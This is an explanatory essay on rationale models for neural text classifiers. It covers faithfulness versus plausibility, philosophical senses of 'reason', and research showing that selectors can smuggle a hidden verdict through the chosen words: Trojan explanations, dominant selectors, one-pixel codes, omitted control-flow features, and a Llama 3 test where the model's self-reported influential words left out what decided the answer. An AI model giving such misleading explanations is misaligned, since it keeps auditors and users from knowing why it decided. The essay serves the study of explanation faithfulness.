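# When a Model's Rationale Counts as Its Reason: Philosophical Criteria for Explaining Neural Predictions

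## Rationale models and three senses of "reason"

A rationale model is a neural network system that makes each prediction from an excerpt of its input and shows the excerpt beside the prediction. The input is usually text and the task is usually classification, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) because ordinary neural classifiers give little beyond an answer. Someone who has to act on that answer, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, needs to check what it is based on. They called the excerpt the rationale.

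People who build rationale models describe the rationale as the explanation of the prediction, its justification, or sometimes the reason for it. These are different claims, and a rationale can meet the requirements for one but not another. Philosophers who study explanation, belief and action have worked out what each requires.

### Selector and classifier

The model has two parts, usually both neural networks. The selector receives the whole input and decides, word by word, what to keep. The classifier receives only what the selector kept, and outputs the prediction. The selector's decisions form a mask: a string of ones and zeros, one digit per word. With x for the input, s for the selector and c for the classifier, the whole model is

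prediction = c(s(x) ⊙ x)

Here s(x) is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies mask and input position by position, so that a word times one stays as it was and a word times zero becomes a blank. The product s(x) ⊙ x is the rationale. (The formula comes, in other letters, from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*.)

Take a review of thirteen words, invented for the purpose:

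> A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me.

The model first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the word. The selector processes all thirteen vectors and assigns each position a probability of being kept. Context can matter here, so the probability for "superb" may depend on the "but" four words earlier. Suppose the probabilities come out high for "acting", "is" and "superb" and low everywhere else. The mask is then

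0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0

Multiplication turns ten vectors into zeros and leaves three unchanged. The classifier receives ten blanks and the words "acting is superb", but nothing about the slow start or the moving ending. From this input it computes, say, a 97 per cent probability that the review is favourable. The user sees the label "positive" and the review with those three words highlighted.

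Lei and colleagues called the selector a generator and the classifier an encoder. Other authors call them the extractor and the predictor, and some call the rationale a highlight.

### How the selector learns what to keep

Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. The training data consist of texts with their labels, and the only signal is whether the final prediction came out right. Lei and colleagues asked two things of a rationale: it should be short, and it should suffice, meaning that the classifier should reach nearly the same prediction from the excerpt as from the full text. They wrote these demands, plus a preference for unbroken phrases, into a cost that training pushes down:

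cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. In the film review, selecting "acting is superb" keeps three words and involves two switches, one into the phrase and one out of it. Selecting "slow", "superb" and "moved" also keeps three words but involves six switches, so that mask receives a larger penalty even if the classifier does equally well on it. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) points out that without the length penalty, the selector could keep the entire text, which would make the model an ordinary classifier.

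The mask's ones and zeros make the model hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and a digit that jumps from zero to one has no useful gradient. Trying every mask is also impractical. A thirteen-word text has 8,192 possible masks, and a beer review of average length in Lei and colleagues' training data, about 145 words, has more than 10⁴³.

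Their way round this was policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. For each text the selector draws a few masks at random according to its current probabilities, the classifier predicts from each, and the procedure records the costs. The gradient of the expected cost with respect to the selector's parameters equals the average, over masks drawn this way, of

cost × gradient of log p(mask | x)

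so a handful of draws gives a usable estimate. Training then makes expensive masks less probable relative to cheap ones. If the selector happens to draw "slow start" for the film review and the classifier answers "negative", that mask is expensive and its probability tends to fall. Meanwhile the classifier is adapting to whatever excerpts arrive. Each network learns from the other's current output, at a stage when both are bad, which Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call a "chicken and egg" problem.

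Bastings and colleagues replaced the random binary draws with a continuous relaxation. Their selector draws each mask value from a distribution over the numbers between zero and one, stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1. Values below zero are then set to exactly zero, and values above one to exactly one. Many draws therefore give a clean "drop" or "keep", yet the values still respond smoothly to the selector's parameters, so ordinary gradients work. However, a word can be partly kept, with its vector scaled down instead of blanked. On the ratings for "palate" in the beer data, with 7 per cent of words selected, 89.8 per cent of the selected words lay in passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 80.5 per cent for Bastings and colleagues' reimplementation of the older method.

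Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, gave up joint training. Their system, FRESH, works in stages. A first network trains on whole texts and is used only to score each word's importance. The scores come from its attention weights (which set how much the network draws on each position) or from its gradients. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken run of words, such as the best run of three in the film review. Optionally, another network learns to imitate these choices. Finally, a new classifier trains on the excerpts alone. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the importance scores may be a poor guide to how the first network worked, but they regard this as harmless because the final classifier had access only to the excerpt.

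These three methods date from 2016 to 2020, but researchers are still developing such models. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) start from the same pair of networks. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) apply the idea to credit and genetic data in *Hide&Seek*.

### The bottleneck argument

Defenders of calling the rationale an explanation would argue, roughly, that the classifier computed "positive" from only three words, so the rest of the review could not have contributed to the result. On this view, whatever the classifier relied on must be in those three words, and anyone who has them has what the prediction is based on.

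A defender can also offer a test, which is to hold the mask fixed and rewrite the rest of the review, so that the slow start becomes a dreadful one and the ending puts the reviewer to sleep. The classifier's output will not change. Much of the argument's appeal is that we can know this in advance without understanding the classifier, however large and complex the network is. Jain and colleagues accordingly describe their excerpts as faithful "by construction", and Dai and Goebel write that the design guarantees that the selected features are the ones the prediction used.

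Explanations computed after a prediction have no such guarantee. LIME, one of the best-known tools, makes many small changes to an input, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes on average across the possible combinations of features. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) presents a method that produces something closer to a rationale. It takes a finished classifier and searches for a mask that blanks out as much of the text as possible while keeping the score for the chosen label high. Applied to the film review, it might well highlight "acting is superb". The screen would look the same as before, but this classifier used all thirteen words, and the highlight is a hypothesis about which of them mattered.

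Such hypotheses can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Jain and colleagues point out that in a modern language network, the vector at the position of "superb" already contains information from the surrounding words. A large attention weight at that position is therefore not a large weight on the word itself, and a heatmap over the original text is misleading. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that many after-the-fact methods produce reasonable-looking explanations even for networks with random weights.

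If the bottleneck argument works, it also makes the rationale useful. Jacovi and Goldberg list what people want highlights for. Someone disputing a decision can complain that the model ignored the slow start, or can accept the three highlighted words but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. A developer can likewise sort errors into wrong selections and wrong predictions from a good selection. Dai and Goebel show one such error, in which a small rationale model misjudged an IMDB film review because the reviewer had also criticised a television adaptation. A user who does not know the right answer can trust the model less when the highlight falls on punctuation.

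Some recent designs drop the restriction that the argument needs. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train one network to classify the full text and to mark the words that count towards each label. They defend its highlights on the different ground that training fits the highlights to the classifier and never the reverse. For models that keep the restriction, the argument does establish that the dropped words make no further difference once the mask is fixed. It is harder to show that the rationale explains the prediction, because the selector had access to the whole review and, as Zheng and colleagues object, may encode its own classification in its choice of words.

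### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. If a classifier relied on the length of a review, an after-the-fact highlight on "superb" would be plausible but unfaithful. The rationale "and the" would be implausible, but it could accurately record what a badly trained classifier used.

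Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. For Jain and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg report the broad definition, accuracy about the model's true reasoning process, but observe that in practice researchers accept a highlight as faithful when the highlighted text was provably the classifier's only input. This last standard is far easier to meet. Every model with a strict bottleneck meets it by design, whatever its selector does, because the standard places no condition on the selector. Much of the confidence in rationale models comes from proving faithfulness in this narrow sense and then using the word in the broad sense.

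The best-known early results concern plausibility instead. When Lei and colleagues tested their model on ratings of a beer's appearance, it selected 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of those fell in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure for a comparison model based on attention weights was 80.6 per cent. This is good agreement with human readers, and it shows that the selector found the passage a person would have pointed to, but it doesn't show what the system did with that passage.

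### Explaining, motivating, favouring

Researchers in this area move easily from talking about causes to talking about reasons. Lei and colleagues present their excerpts as "justifications". Dai and Goebel describe a large model teaching a small one which features are important and that the prediction is what it is "because of these features". Ellinson and colleagues write that selecting important inputs can "present a reason for a prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg object to the word "rationale", which entered the field through human annotators' grounds for their labels. They argue that "rationalization" attributes to the selection a human intention that the model may not bear out.

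Philosophers distinguish at least three senses of "reason". An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened. A motivating reason is the consideration for which somebody believes or does something. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief, action or decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives an example that, with one addition, distinguishes all three senses of "reason". A Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for introducing it. But the Chancellor is corrupt, and she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, and it does not count in favour of the tax as public policy. To this example we can add the question of why the country got the tax when it did. Part of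 the answer is that the Chancellor is corrupt. Her corruption is therefore an explanatory reason for her action, but it is neither the reason for which she acted nor a reason in favour of what she did.

Jonathan Dancy, whose view the encyclopedia reports, holds that we have a single notion of a reason and use it to answer different questions. The three senses of "reason" therefore don't require three kinds of entity. If the Chancellor had been honest, the expected fall in obesity would have explained both what favoured the tax and what moved her. Problems arise when someone has evidence that a reason answers one question but offers it as the answer to another.

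A classifier's output is more like a judgement than an action, and the same distinctions apply to belief. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the philosophical literature on reasons for belief, describes a woman, Jessie, whose brain lesion causes some groundless beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for holding them. Her beliefs lack what philosophers call the basing relation, the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Philosophers disagree about whether the right sort of causation is enough to establish this relation.

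In the film review, the output "positive" has many explanatory reasons, including the three words that reached the classifier, the trained weights, and the fact that "superb" appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training. The fact that the reviewer calls the acting superb is also a normative reason to believe that she liked the film, and it would still be one if no model had processed the review or if a coin toss had produced the label. The bottleneck argument, if it succeeds, supports only a claim about explanatory reasons. It does not show that the classifier has a motivating reason, which would require a system that can judge something in light of a consideration. It also does not show that the words support the label, which can be determined only by reading them.

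### What a rational explanation would be

Someone who calls a highlight a rational explanation may mean that it identifies the considerations the system responded to. They may instead mean that it identifies considerations that support the output, or that it gives the reader good grounds for believing something about the model.

A crude model separates the three senses. Suppose a network labels a review "positive" whenever it contains fewer than two commas, and a separate program highlights the most favourable phrase for display. Our review has one comma, so the network labels it "positive" and the program highlights "acting is superb". The highlighted words support the label very well, but the network did not respond to them. Now suppose an accurate notice about the commas replaces the highlight. The notice identifies exactly what the network responded to, though the number of commas has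 no bearing on whether the reviewer enjoyed herself. It also gives the reader excellent grounds for believing that she should not use the model.

How well a highlight justifies a reader's belief about the model depends on the belief. In a true rationale model, the highlight is good evidence that the classifier received "acting is superb". It is much weaker evidence that the model would have answered "negative" had the acting been dreadful, because changing the review can change the mask, and the selector might then have kept "ending moved me". Faithfulness concerns whether the highlight shows what the system responded to. Plausibility measures whether readers find the cited words convincing, which is related to whether the words support the output but doesn't establish it.

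"Rational" has two standard senses. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the case of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. An onlooker can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about her cooking. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to normative reasons. Way's (2022) review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* gives the examples of believing what the evidence supports and making sensible decisions. The philosopher Daniel Fogal counts betting everything one has on a fair coin landing heads as a failure of substantive rationality.

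A person can be coherent without responding correctly to her reasons. A baseball fan who overrates her evidence and concludes that the Orioles will win today has a belief that her evidence does not support, though none of her attitudes conflict. Some philosophers still hope to derive coherence from responsiveness to reasons. They argue that incoherent attitudes are faulty because at least one of them must lack support, whatever the evidence. Critics reply with a case in which your reasons permit a trip to the supermarket but do not require it. You intend to go and believe that you must get on your bike to do so, but you do not intend to get on your bike. Each of these is permissible on its own, but the combination is incoherent. Defenders answer that intending to go gives you a new reason to get on the bike. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) side with the critics in *Which Reasons?* and argue that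 coherence is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

The substantive sense is the demanding one for a rationale model. The comma-counting network is consistent, since it always gives the same label to reviews with the same number of commas, but it does not respond to anything that matters. Even its consistency is not structural rationality in the strict sense, which applies to beliefs and intentions rather than to outputs as such.

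The substantive sense also leaves open whose evidence counts. In a case that the encyclopedia takes from John Broome, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational if she eats it. Many philosophers conclude that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons that their evidence makes available. The question of whose evidence counts also arises if the selector receives a different review, "Nobody could say the acting is superb", and again keeps the last three words, and the classifier again outputs "positive". That output is correct given the three words but plainly wrong given the whole review. The classifier, like Lois, lacks the decisive evidence, but the selector received all seven words.

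## How a selector can pass the answer through the rationale

A selector that can work out the answer from the whole input can choose words that make the classifier output that answer. The selector has then made the decision before there is any excerpt to explain it.

### Counting words instead of reading them

Zheng and colleagues describe a model that works this way by design. It starts with an ordinary classifier, c′, trained on whole reviews with no restriction. A selector, s′, runs c′ and keeps the first word of the review if c′ outputs "positive", or the first two words if c′ outputs "negative". A second classifier, c, then learns to reproduce the output of c′ from the excerpt alone:

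review → c′ → s′ → c → label

If c′ outputs "positive" for the film review about the slow start and the superb acting, the selector keeps only "A", and c outputs "positive" because it received one word. If c′ outputs "negative", the selector keeps "A slow", and c outputs "negative" because it received two words. Since c only has to count words, it can match c′ on every review, and the whole model is as accurate as an unrestricted classifier.

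This model passes the bottleneck argument's test, since rewriting the other twelve words under a fixed mask leaves the output at "positive". But the highlight doesn't show why the review counted as favourable. The classification happened inside c′, which is as opaque as any other neural classifier.

The training penalty that Lei and colleagues use would not discourage such a code either, because it grows with the number of words kept and the number of switches between keeping and dropping words. Keeping "A" takes one word and one switch, "A slow" takes two words and one switch, and "Acting is superb" takes three words and two switches. If the predictions are equally accurate, the code receives a lower penalty than the genuine excerpt.

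Anyone who saw "A" highlighted as the explanation would suspect a fault, so Zheng and colleagues also give a disguised version. The selector now keeps the three most positive words in the review when c′ outputs "positive", and the three most negative when c′ outputs "negative". It ranks words by how close their vectors are to those of words on a fixed list of positive and negative words. For the film review, a "positive" from c′ might produce "superb", "moved" and "acting", while a "negative" would produce an excerpt that includes "slow". Either excerpt would look like sensible evidence for its label, but c′ determines which one the reader sees, and the reader has no access to c′.

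An auditor who inspected this selector would find a complete classifier inside it. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, removes this evidence. A single network s learns to produce the masks that c′ and s′ produced together, so the model is now a selector followed by a classifier, like any other rationale model. The new selector is just as opaque, because its masks still follow the verdicts of c′, but the rule is now spread across the weights of s and cannot be found as a separate component.

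The construction shows that the architecture alone does not rule out this behaviour, though it does not show that existing models work this way. Nobody would build such a model in good faith, but Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn the same behaviour in ordinary training.

They also compare the rationale with the embedding in an image classifier, the list of numbers that is the final layer's only input. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings. Yet researchers rarely offer the embedding as the explanation of a prediction, because they do not understand the network that computes it. People can read the words in a rationale, unlike the numbers in an embedding, but they would still misunderstand why the disguised selector chose those words.

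### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term Trojan explanation for an excerpt that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. They give three forms:

- The mask can carry the label by itself, as in the word-counting model.
- Particular symbols can stand for labels, with commas for one class and full stops for another.
- One class can serve as the default, so that the absence of evidence for any other class becomes the signal for it.

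The list is open-ended because whether a signal is unexpected depends on the reader. A highlight containing only a comma may be a reliable signal to the classifier, but a user who sees it will probably conclude that the model is broken.

A dominant selector does its work with words that look reasonable. It decides on the basis of some words and then passes on others that will lead the classifier to the same decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is this invented review:

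> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

Suppose that "Iran" predicts negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does in the training data, because people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate the passages human annotators mark, and that annotators avoid citing a country as grounds for a bad review. The selector decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed" as the highlight, leaving "Iran" out. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the prediction to "positive". When the prediction is wrong, a user would attribute the error to a misreading of "disappointed" and would not discover the prejudice behind it.

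The classifier learns to rely on "disappointed", even though it is the weaker clue, because of how the selector chooses when to pass the word on. Suppose that 100 training reviews contain the word, 60 of them negative and 40 positive. A classifier that saw the word in all 100 would learn to give "negative" a probability of about 60 per cent. But the selector passes the word on only after classifying a review as negative from other evidence. If those classifications are right 95 per cent of the time, then 95 per cent of the excerpts reading "disappointed" come from negative reviews, and the classifier learns to treat the word as almost conclusive. The classifier does respond to "disappointed", but the word has become strong evidence only because of the selector's hidden decision.

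Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine two models that label a long, mixed review of a book holder "positive". One highlights only the word "nice". The other highlights enough of the praise and the complaints to serve as a summary. Suppose someone claims the holder's sturdiness made no difference to the decision. If the rationale is only "nice", nobody can check this, because the selector may have weighed the sturdiness before it chose the word. The claim seems easier to check against the summary, because the classifier apparently still had something to decide. But the architecture does not guarantee that the summary is faithful either.

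### Predicting the decision from the mask

If the mask carries a signal, another model should be able to predict the decision from the mask without seeing any words. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this on three rationale models by training another network to predict each model's decision from the mask's ones and zeros alone. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent on four tasks, with a dash where training failed.

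| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Clinical-trial findings (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Lei and colleagues' model has the highest score for a two-way choice, 69.1 per cent on IMDB. FRESH usually scores lower but still above chance, so the mask carries some information about the answer even when the classifier is trained separately.

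A second test used only the excerpt's length and its counts of commas, full stops, dashes, capital letters and a few other symbols to predict the model's decision. For Lei and colleagues' model on IMDB, these counts predicted the decision with 57.8 per cent accuracy. The same counts from the full reviews gave 51.2 per cent, so selection had made the decision easier to guess from features that should be irrelevant.

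Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the tests show only that the information is available in the excerpt, not that the classifier uses it. If people who like a film tend to say so in the last sentence, while people who dislike it complain throughout, even a selector that only picks out the relevant words will produce different masks for the two groups. The classifier might ignore this pattern and use only the words. Still, the tests undermine the assumption that a rationale conveys only the meaning of its words.

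### One pixel is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that for a common type of training, the best possible solution is such a code. In this setup, a selector and a classifier train together, with a penalty that rises with the number of features (parts of the input, such as words or pixels) the selector keeps. Their lemma states that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector keeps at most one feature at the optimum.

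The proof is a counting argument. There are D ways to keep exactly one of an input's D features, so if there are K classes and K is no larger than D, the selector can assign a different feature to each class. It predicts the class from the full input and keeps only the feature assigned to that class. The classifier then identifies the class from which feature was kept, ignoring the feature's value. The predictions are perfect and the penalty is close to its minimum, so any solution that keeps more features scores worse.

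Real labels are often uncertain, and a second lemma covers that case. The classifier can assign a probability to each mask. With thirteen words and at most three kept, there are 1 + 13 + 78 + 286 = 378 possible masks, so the selector could signal 378 different degrees of confidence in "positive" without the classifier using any of the words.

Jethani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, far more positions than a code for ten digits needs. L2X, an existing method that trains its selector and classifier together, reached 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8 per cent for a classifier given the entire image. No single pixel can distinguish ten digits by its brightness. A separate evaluator, trained on random sets of pixels so that it could not learn the code, reached 11.4 per cent from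 the same selections. Another jointly trained model marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few pixels or none, much like Jacovi and Goldberg's default class.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training may never reach. A language model's selector is also trained toward other goals, such as choosing unbroken phrases. Still, there is evidence that text models develop codes without being designed to. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, called the problem degeneration. In their theoretical example, the selector keeps the first word for one class and the last word for the other. In their experiments, they gave the selector a predicted label as an extra input, which made a code easier to form. On short reviews of a beer's appearance, the classifier then reached 87.0 per cent from about eight words, against 87.1 per cent from the full text.

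The discarded words were very informative. A new classifier trained only on them reached 85.8 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent when the selection was random. The selector had therefore produced an almost ideal excerpt while leaving out more useful content than a random selection would have. One reviewer likened a beer to swamp water, and from that review a model of this kind kept ". looks", "no" and "no".

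Yu and colleagues responded by adding an adversary, a network that tries to predict the label from the discarded words. The selector is penalized when the adversary does well, so it has to move informative words into the rationale. Accuracy from the discarded words fell to 73.6 per cent, while accuracy from the rationale stayed at 85.3 per cent. This makes rationales more complete, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can include every relevant word and still signal the answer by adding the first word or the first two. The classifier may use only that signal, which is harder to notice in a fuller rationale.

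Codes can also form without the extra label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its rationale network degenerated in most cases, and that this tended to involve position, often the first sentence. The remedy was to discard any saved version of the model in which the positions chosen for the two classes were too far apart.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how joint training could create such a code. Suppose that full stops are equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, but early in training the selector happens to keep them slightly more often in favourable ones. A full stop is then weak evidence for "positive" in the excerpts, though not in the full reviews. The classifier learns this association, so the selector gets better results by keeping full stops in favourable reviews, which strengthens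 the association. Liu and colleagues show a beer review for which the model's entire rationale was a single full stop, though they say they picked the example for effect.

Their experiments show how readily a classifier learns accidental patterns in the selected text. For reviews of a beer's aroma, they removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it kept an arbitrary tenth of the text. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first classifier's accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised the training data. This selector was not signalling anything, but the risk arises when a selector is also trained to improve accuracy, because it then reinforces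 whatever patterns the classifier has learned.

To test ordinary rationale models, Liu and colleagues trained an attacking selector to search each review for an excerpt that would make the classifier give the wrong label. It often succeeded. Some of these successes may come from mixed reviews, where an attacker can quote real praise from an unfavourable text. But when they also trained the classifier to treat the attacker's excerpts as uninformative, the success rate fell to around 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

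### Leaving out what decides which evidence matters

A selector can also show relevant evidence while hiding something important. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the best further evidence is an image of the heart. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin therefore determines which image matters, and Jethani and colleagues call such an input a control-flow feature.

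Suppose the selector reads the troponin value and passes only the appropriate image to the classifier. The classifier can infer from the type of image which rule to apply, so it doesn't need the troponin value. A doctor looking at the rationale sees a relevant heart scan but cannot tell that troponin affected the prediction. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours this omission whenever each branch uses a different set of features. Including troponin in the rationale would increase the penalty without changing the accuracy.

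In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, the sign of an eleventh number determined which of ten others produced the label, so the eleventh was always relevant. Three jointly trained methods selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the method and dataset. According to the theory, a perfectly optimised model would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where it was selected to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a quota of features large enough to include it.

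Ellinson and colleagues extend the result to cases where the branches may share features. In their example, a café's profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. Many systems replace unselected values with zero, so the selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day and the classifier can learn that zero means "warm". Temperature, which acts as the switch between the branches, then appears in the explanation only on cold days, although it matters every day. If warm and cold days are equally common, the model can omit the switch half the time without losing accuracy. On synthetic data with an even split, INVASE identified the switch as important in about 51 per cent of cases and L2X in about 58 per cent.

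Their own model fills the gaps with random values drawn from the data. The selector can no longer use a zero as a signal, and the median rate for identifying the switch rises to 100 per cent. The theoretical guarantee applies when the filled-in inputs are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector would not meet that condition, because it keeps strongly worded praise or criticism, so the filled-in reviews contain more of it than would occur by chance.

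### A definition of encoding

These cases have something in common that has nothing to do with whether the selected words look sensible. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, state it in terms of probability. Let V be a set of positions in the input, and let E equal 1 when the selector keeps exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes if, for some rationales that actually occur, the label still depends on E once we know the values at V. For such a rationale,

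P(label | values at V, E = 1) ≠ P(label | values at V)

Both sides condition on the words, but the left side also conditions on the fact that the selector chose them. If that extra fact changes the probability of the label, the selection carries information beyond the content of the words.

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with an input of three bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label y copies a with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. If c = 0, y copies b in the same way. The selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c.

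Suppose the rationale shows that a = 1. The selector shows a only when c = 1, and in that case y copies a with probability 0.9. So

P(y = 1 | a = 1, a selected) = 0.9

Now suppose that someone tells us a = 1 without mentioning any selection. Half the time c = 1, and the probability that y = 1 is again 0.9. The other half of the time y copies b, which we know nothing about, so the probability is 0.5. Averaging the two gives

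P(y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 comes from c, which the rationale does not display. If the selector showed c along with the relevant bit, the difference would disappear. Anyone told that a = 1 and c = 1 would already give y = 1 a probability of 0.9, and learning what the selector had kept would add nothing. Puli and colleagues use the phrase "what you see is what you get" to describe explanations that do not encode.

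Zheng and colleagues' word-counting model fits the definition. A review's opening "A" is almost no evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but if the selector kept only the "A", then c′ output "positive", which is strong evidence if c′ is accurate. The disguised version and the troponin case also fit. However, the mask-only test doesn't establish encoding in this sense, because a mask can predict the decision 69.1 per cent of the time without adding any information to the selected words.

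The definition also covers selectors that most people would consider honest. Some reviews that contain "acting is superb" go on to call the film a waste of an evening, and a careful selector would keep the harsher phrase. If it keeps "acting is superb", we can infer that the review probably contains nothing so damning. The choice gives us information that the three words do not, so it encodes to some degree. Encoding therefore doesn't always involve a hidden verdict. The definition identifies rationales that leave out relevant information on which the selection depended, whether because the selector used a private code or because it had room for only one phrase.

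Stopping the classifier from learning a code does not prevent this. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X, whose classifier trains on random excerpts and so never learns the selector's habits. Puli and colleagues ran it on a five-bit version of their example, letting it keep only one bit. On at least 80 per cent of inputs, it made the same choice as the encoding selector, showing the bit that y copied and omitting the bit that determined which one to copy. When shown a = 1, a classifier trained this way should give y = 1 a probability of 0.7, because that is the probability when a is shown at random. Knowing that the selector chose a would justify 0.9, but the classifier does not use that information.

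Puli and colleagues found similar omissions when they asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and list the words it had relied on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The instructions asked for every word that had influenced the selection. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

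In all these calculations y is the true label, so the definition concerns what the selection reveals about the world, such as whether the reviewer liked the film. Puli and colleagues note that one can study the model instead by replacing the true label with the model's output. The two versions can give different results. For example, a selector might count commas and keep the first word of a review with fewer than two commas, or the first two words otherwise. The classifier then outputs "positive" for one word and "negative" for two. If commas have nothing to do with whether people like films, the selection reveals nothing about the true label and does not encode under the first version. But it determines the model's output, so it does encode under the second. Someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did needs the second version.

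Even that version does not show how the classifier used the rationale. In the three-bit example, the most accurate classifier outputs whichever bit it receives. The output is always 1 when the selector shows a = 1, but it is 1 for only three quarters of all inputs with a = 1, because half of those inputs have c = 0 and the classifier then outputs b. The output therefore depends on which bit is selected, even though the classifier responds only to the bit's value, not its position. Bit c affects the answer only by determining which bit the selector passes on.

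## What determines which words are selected

Training determines how the selector in an ordinary rationale model chooses words, and nobody designs it to pass on a verdict. Researchers can test what the selector responds to by changing a word that should make no difference and checking whether the rationale changes. Zheng and colleagues did this for two models, then tested whether people could learn to recognise the changes.

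### Changing one word

They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 11,855 sentences from film reviews labelled on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. They trained one model by Lei and colleagues' policy-gradient method and another by Bastings and colleagues' continuous relaxation. The continuous model gave the right label for 47.3 per cent of the test sentences and kept 24.9 per cent of the words. The policy-gradient model was right for 43.3 per cent and kept 23.1 per cent.

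A program then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. It hid the word, took 30 suggestions for the gap from BERT (a language network pretrained on large amounts of text), and used the most likely one that the lexical database WordNet also lists as a synonym. For instance, it changed "piece" to "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". Five graduate students checked 20 replacements each. They judged that 91 of the 100 had not changed the sentiment, and that the original rationale would still support the prediction in all 91.

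Zheng and colleagues counted only replacements after which the model gave the same label as before. The rationale still changed in 33.5 per cent of these replacements for the continuous model and 22.6 per cent for the policy-gradient model. The table groups these changes by how many words entered or left the rationale and gives each group as a percentage of replacements.

| Words that changed status | Continuous relaxation | Policy gradient |
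|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 77.4 |
| One | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Two | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Three or more | 1.2 | 0.1 |

In the policy-gradient model, 78.3 per cent of the changes in selection were to the replaced word itself, so a synonym was often not selected where the original word had been. In the continuous model, which was more accurate, over 70 per cent were to other words, often five or more positions away. Zheng and colleagues found no clear relation between the replaced word and the words that changed status. The changes were spread over most of the test set, so a few fragile sentences do not account for the result.

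In the user study, graduate students who knew machine learning looked at ten pairs of sentences, before and after a replacement, with the model's real rationales marked. They then answered 20 questions, each offering a real and a false pair of rationales for the same two sentences. They got 45 of 80 answers right. Some looked for clues in grammar or unusual words, and the feedback also mentioned "lots of guessing".

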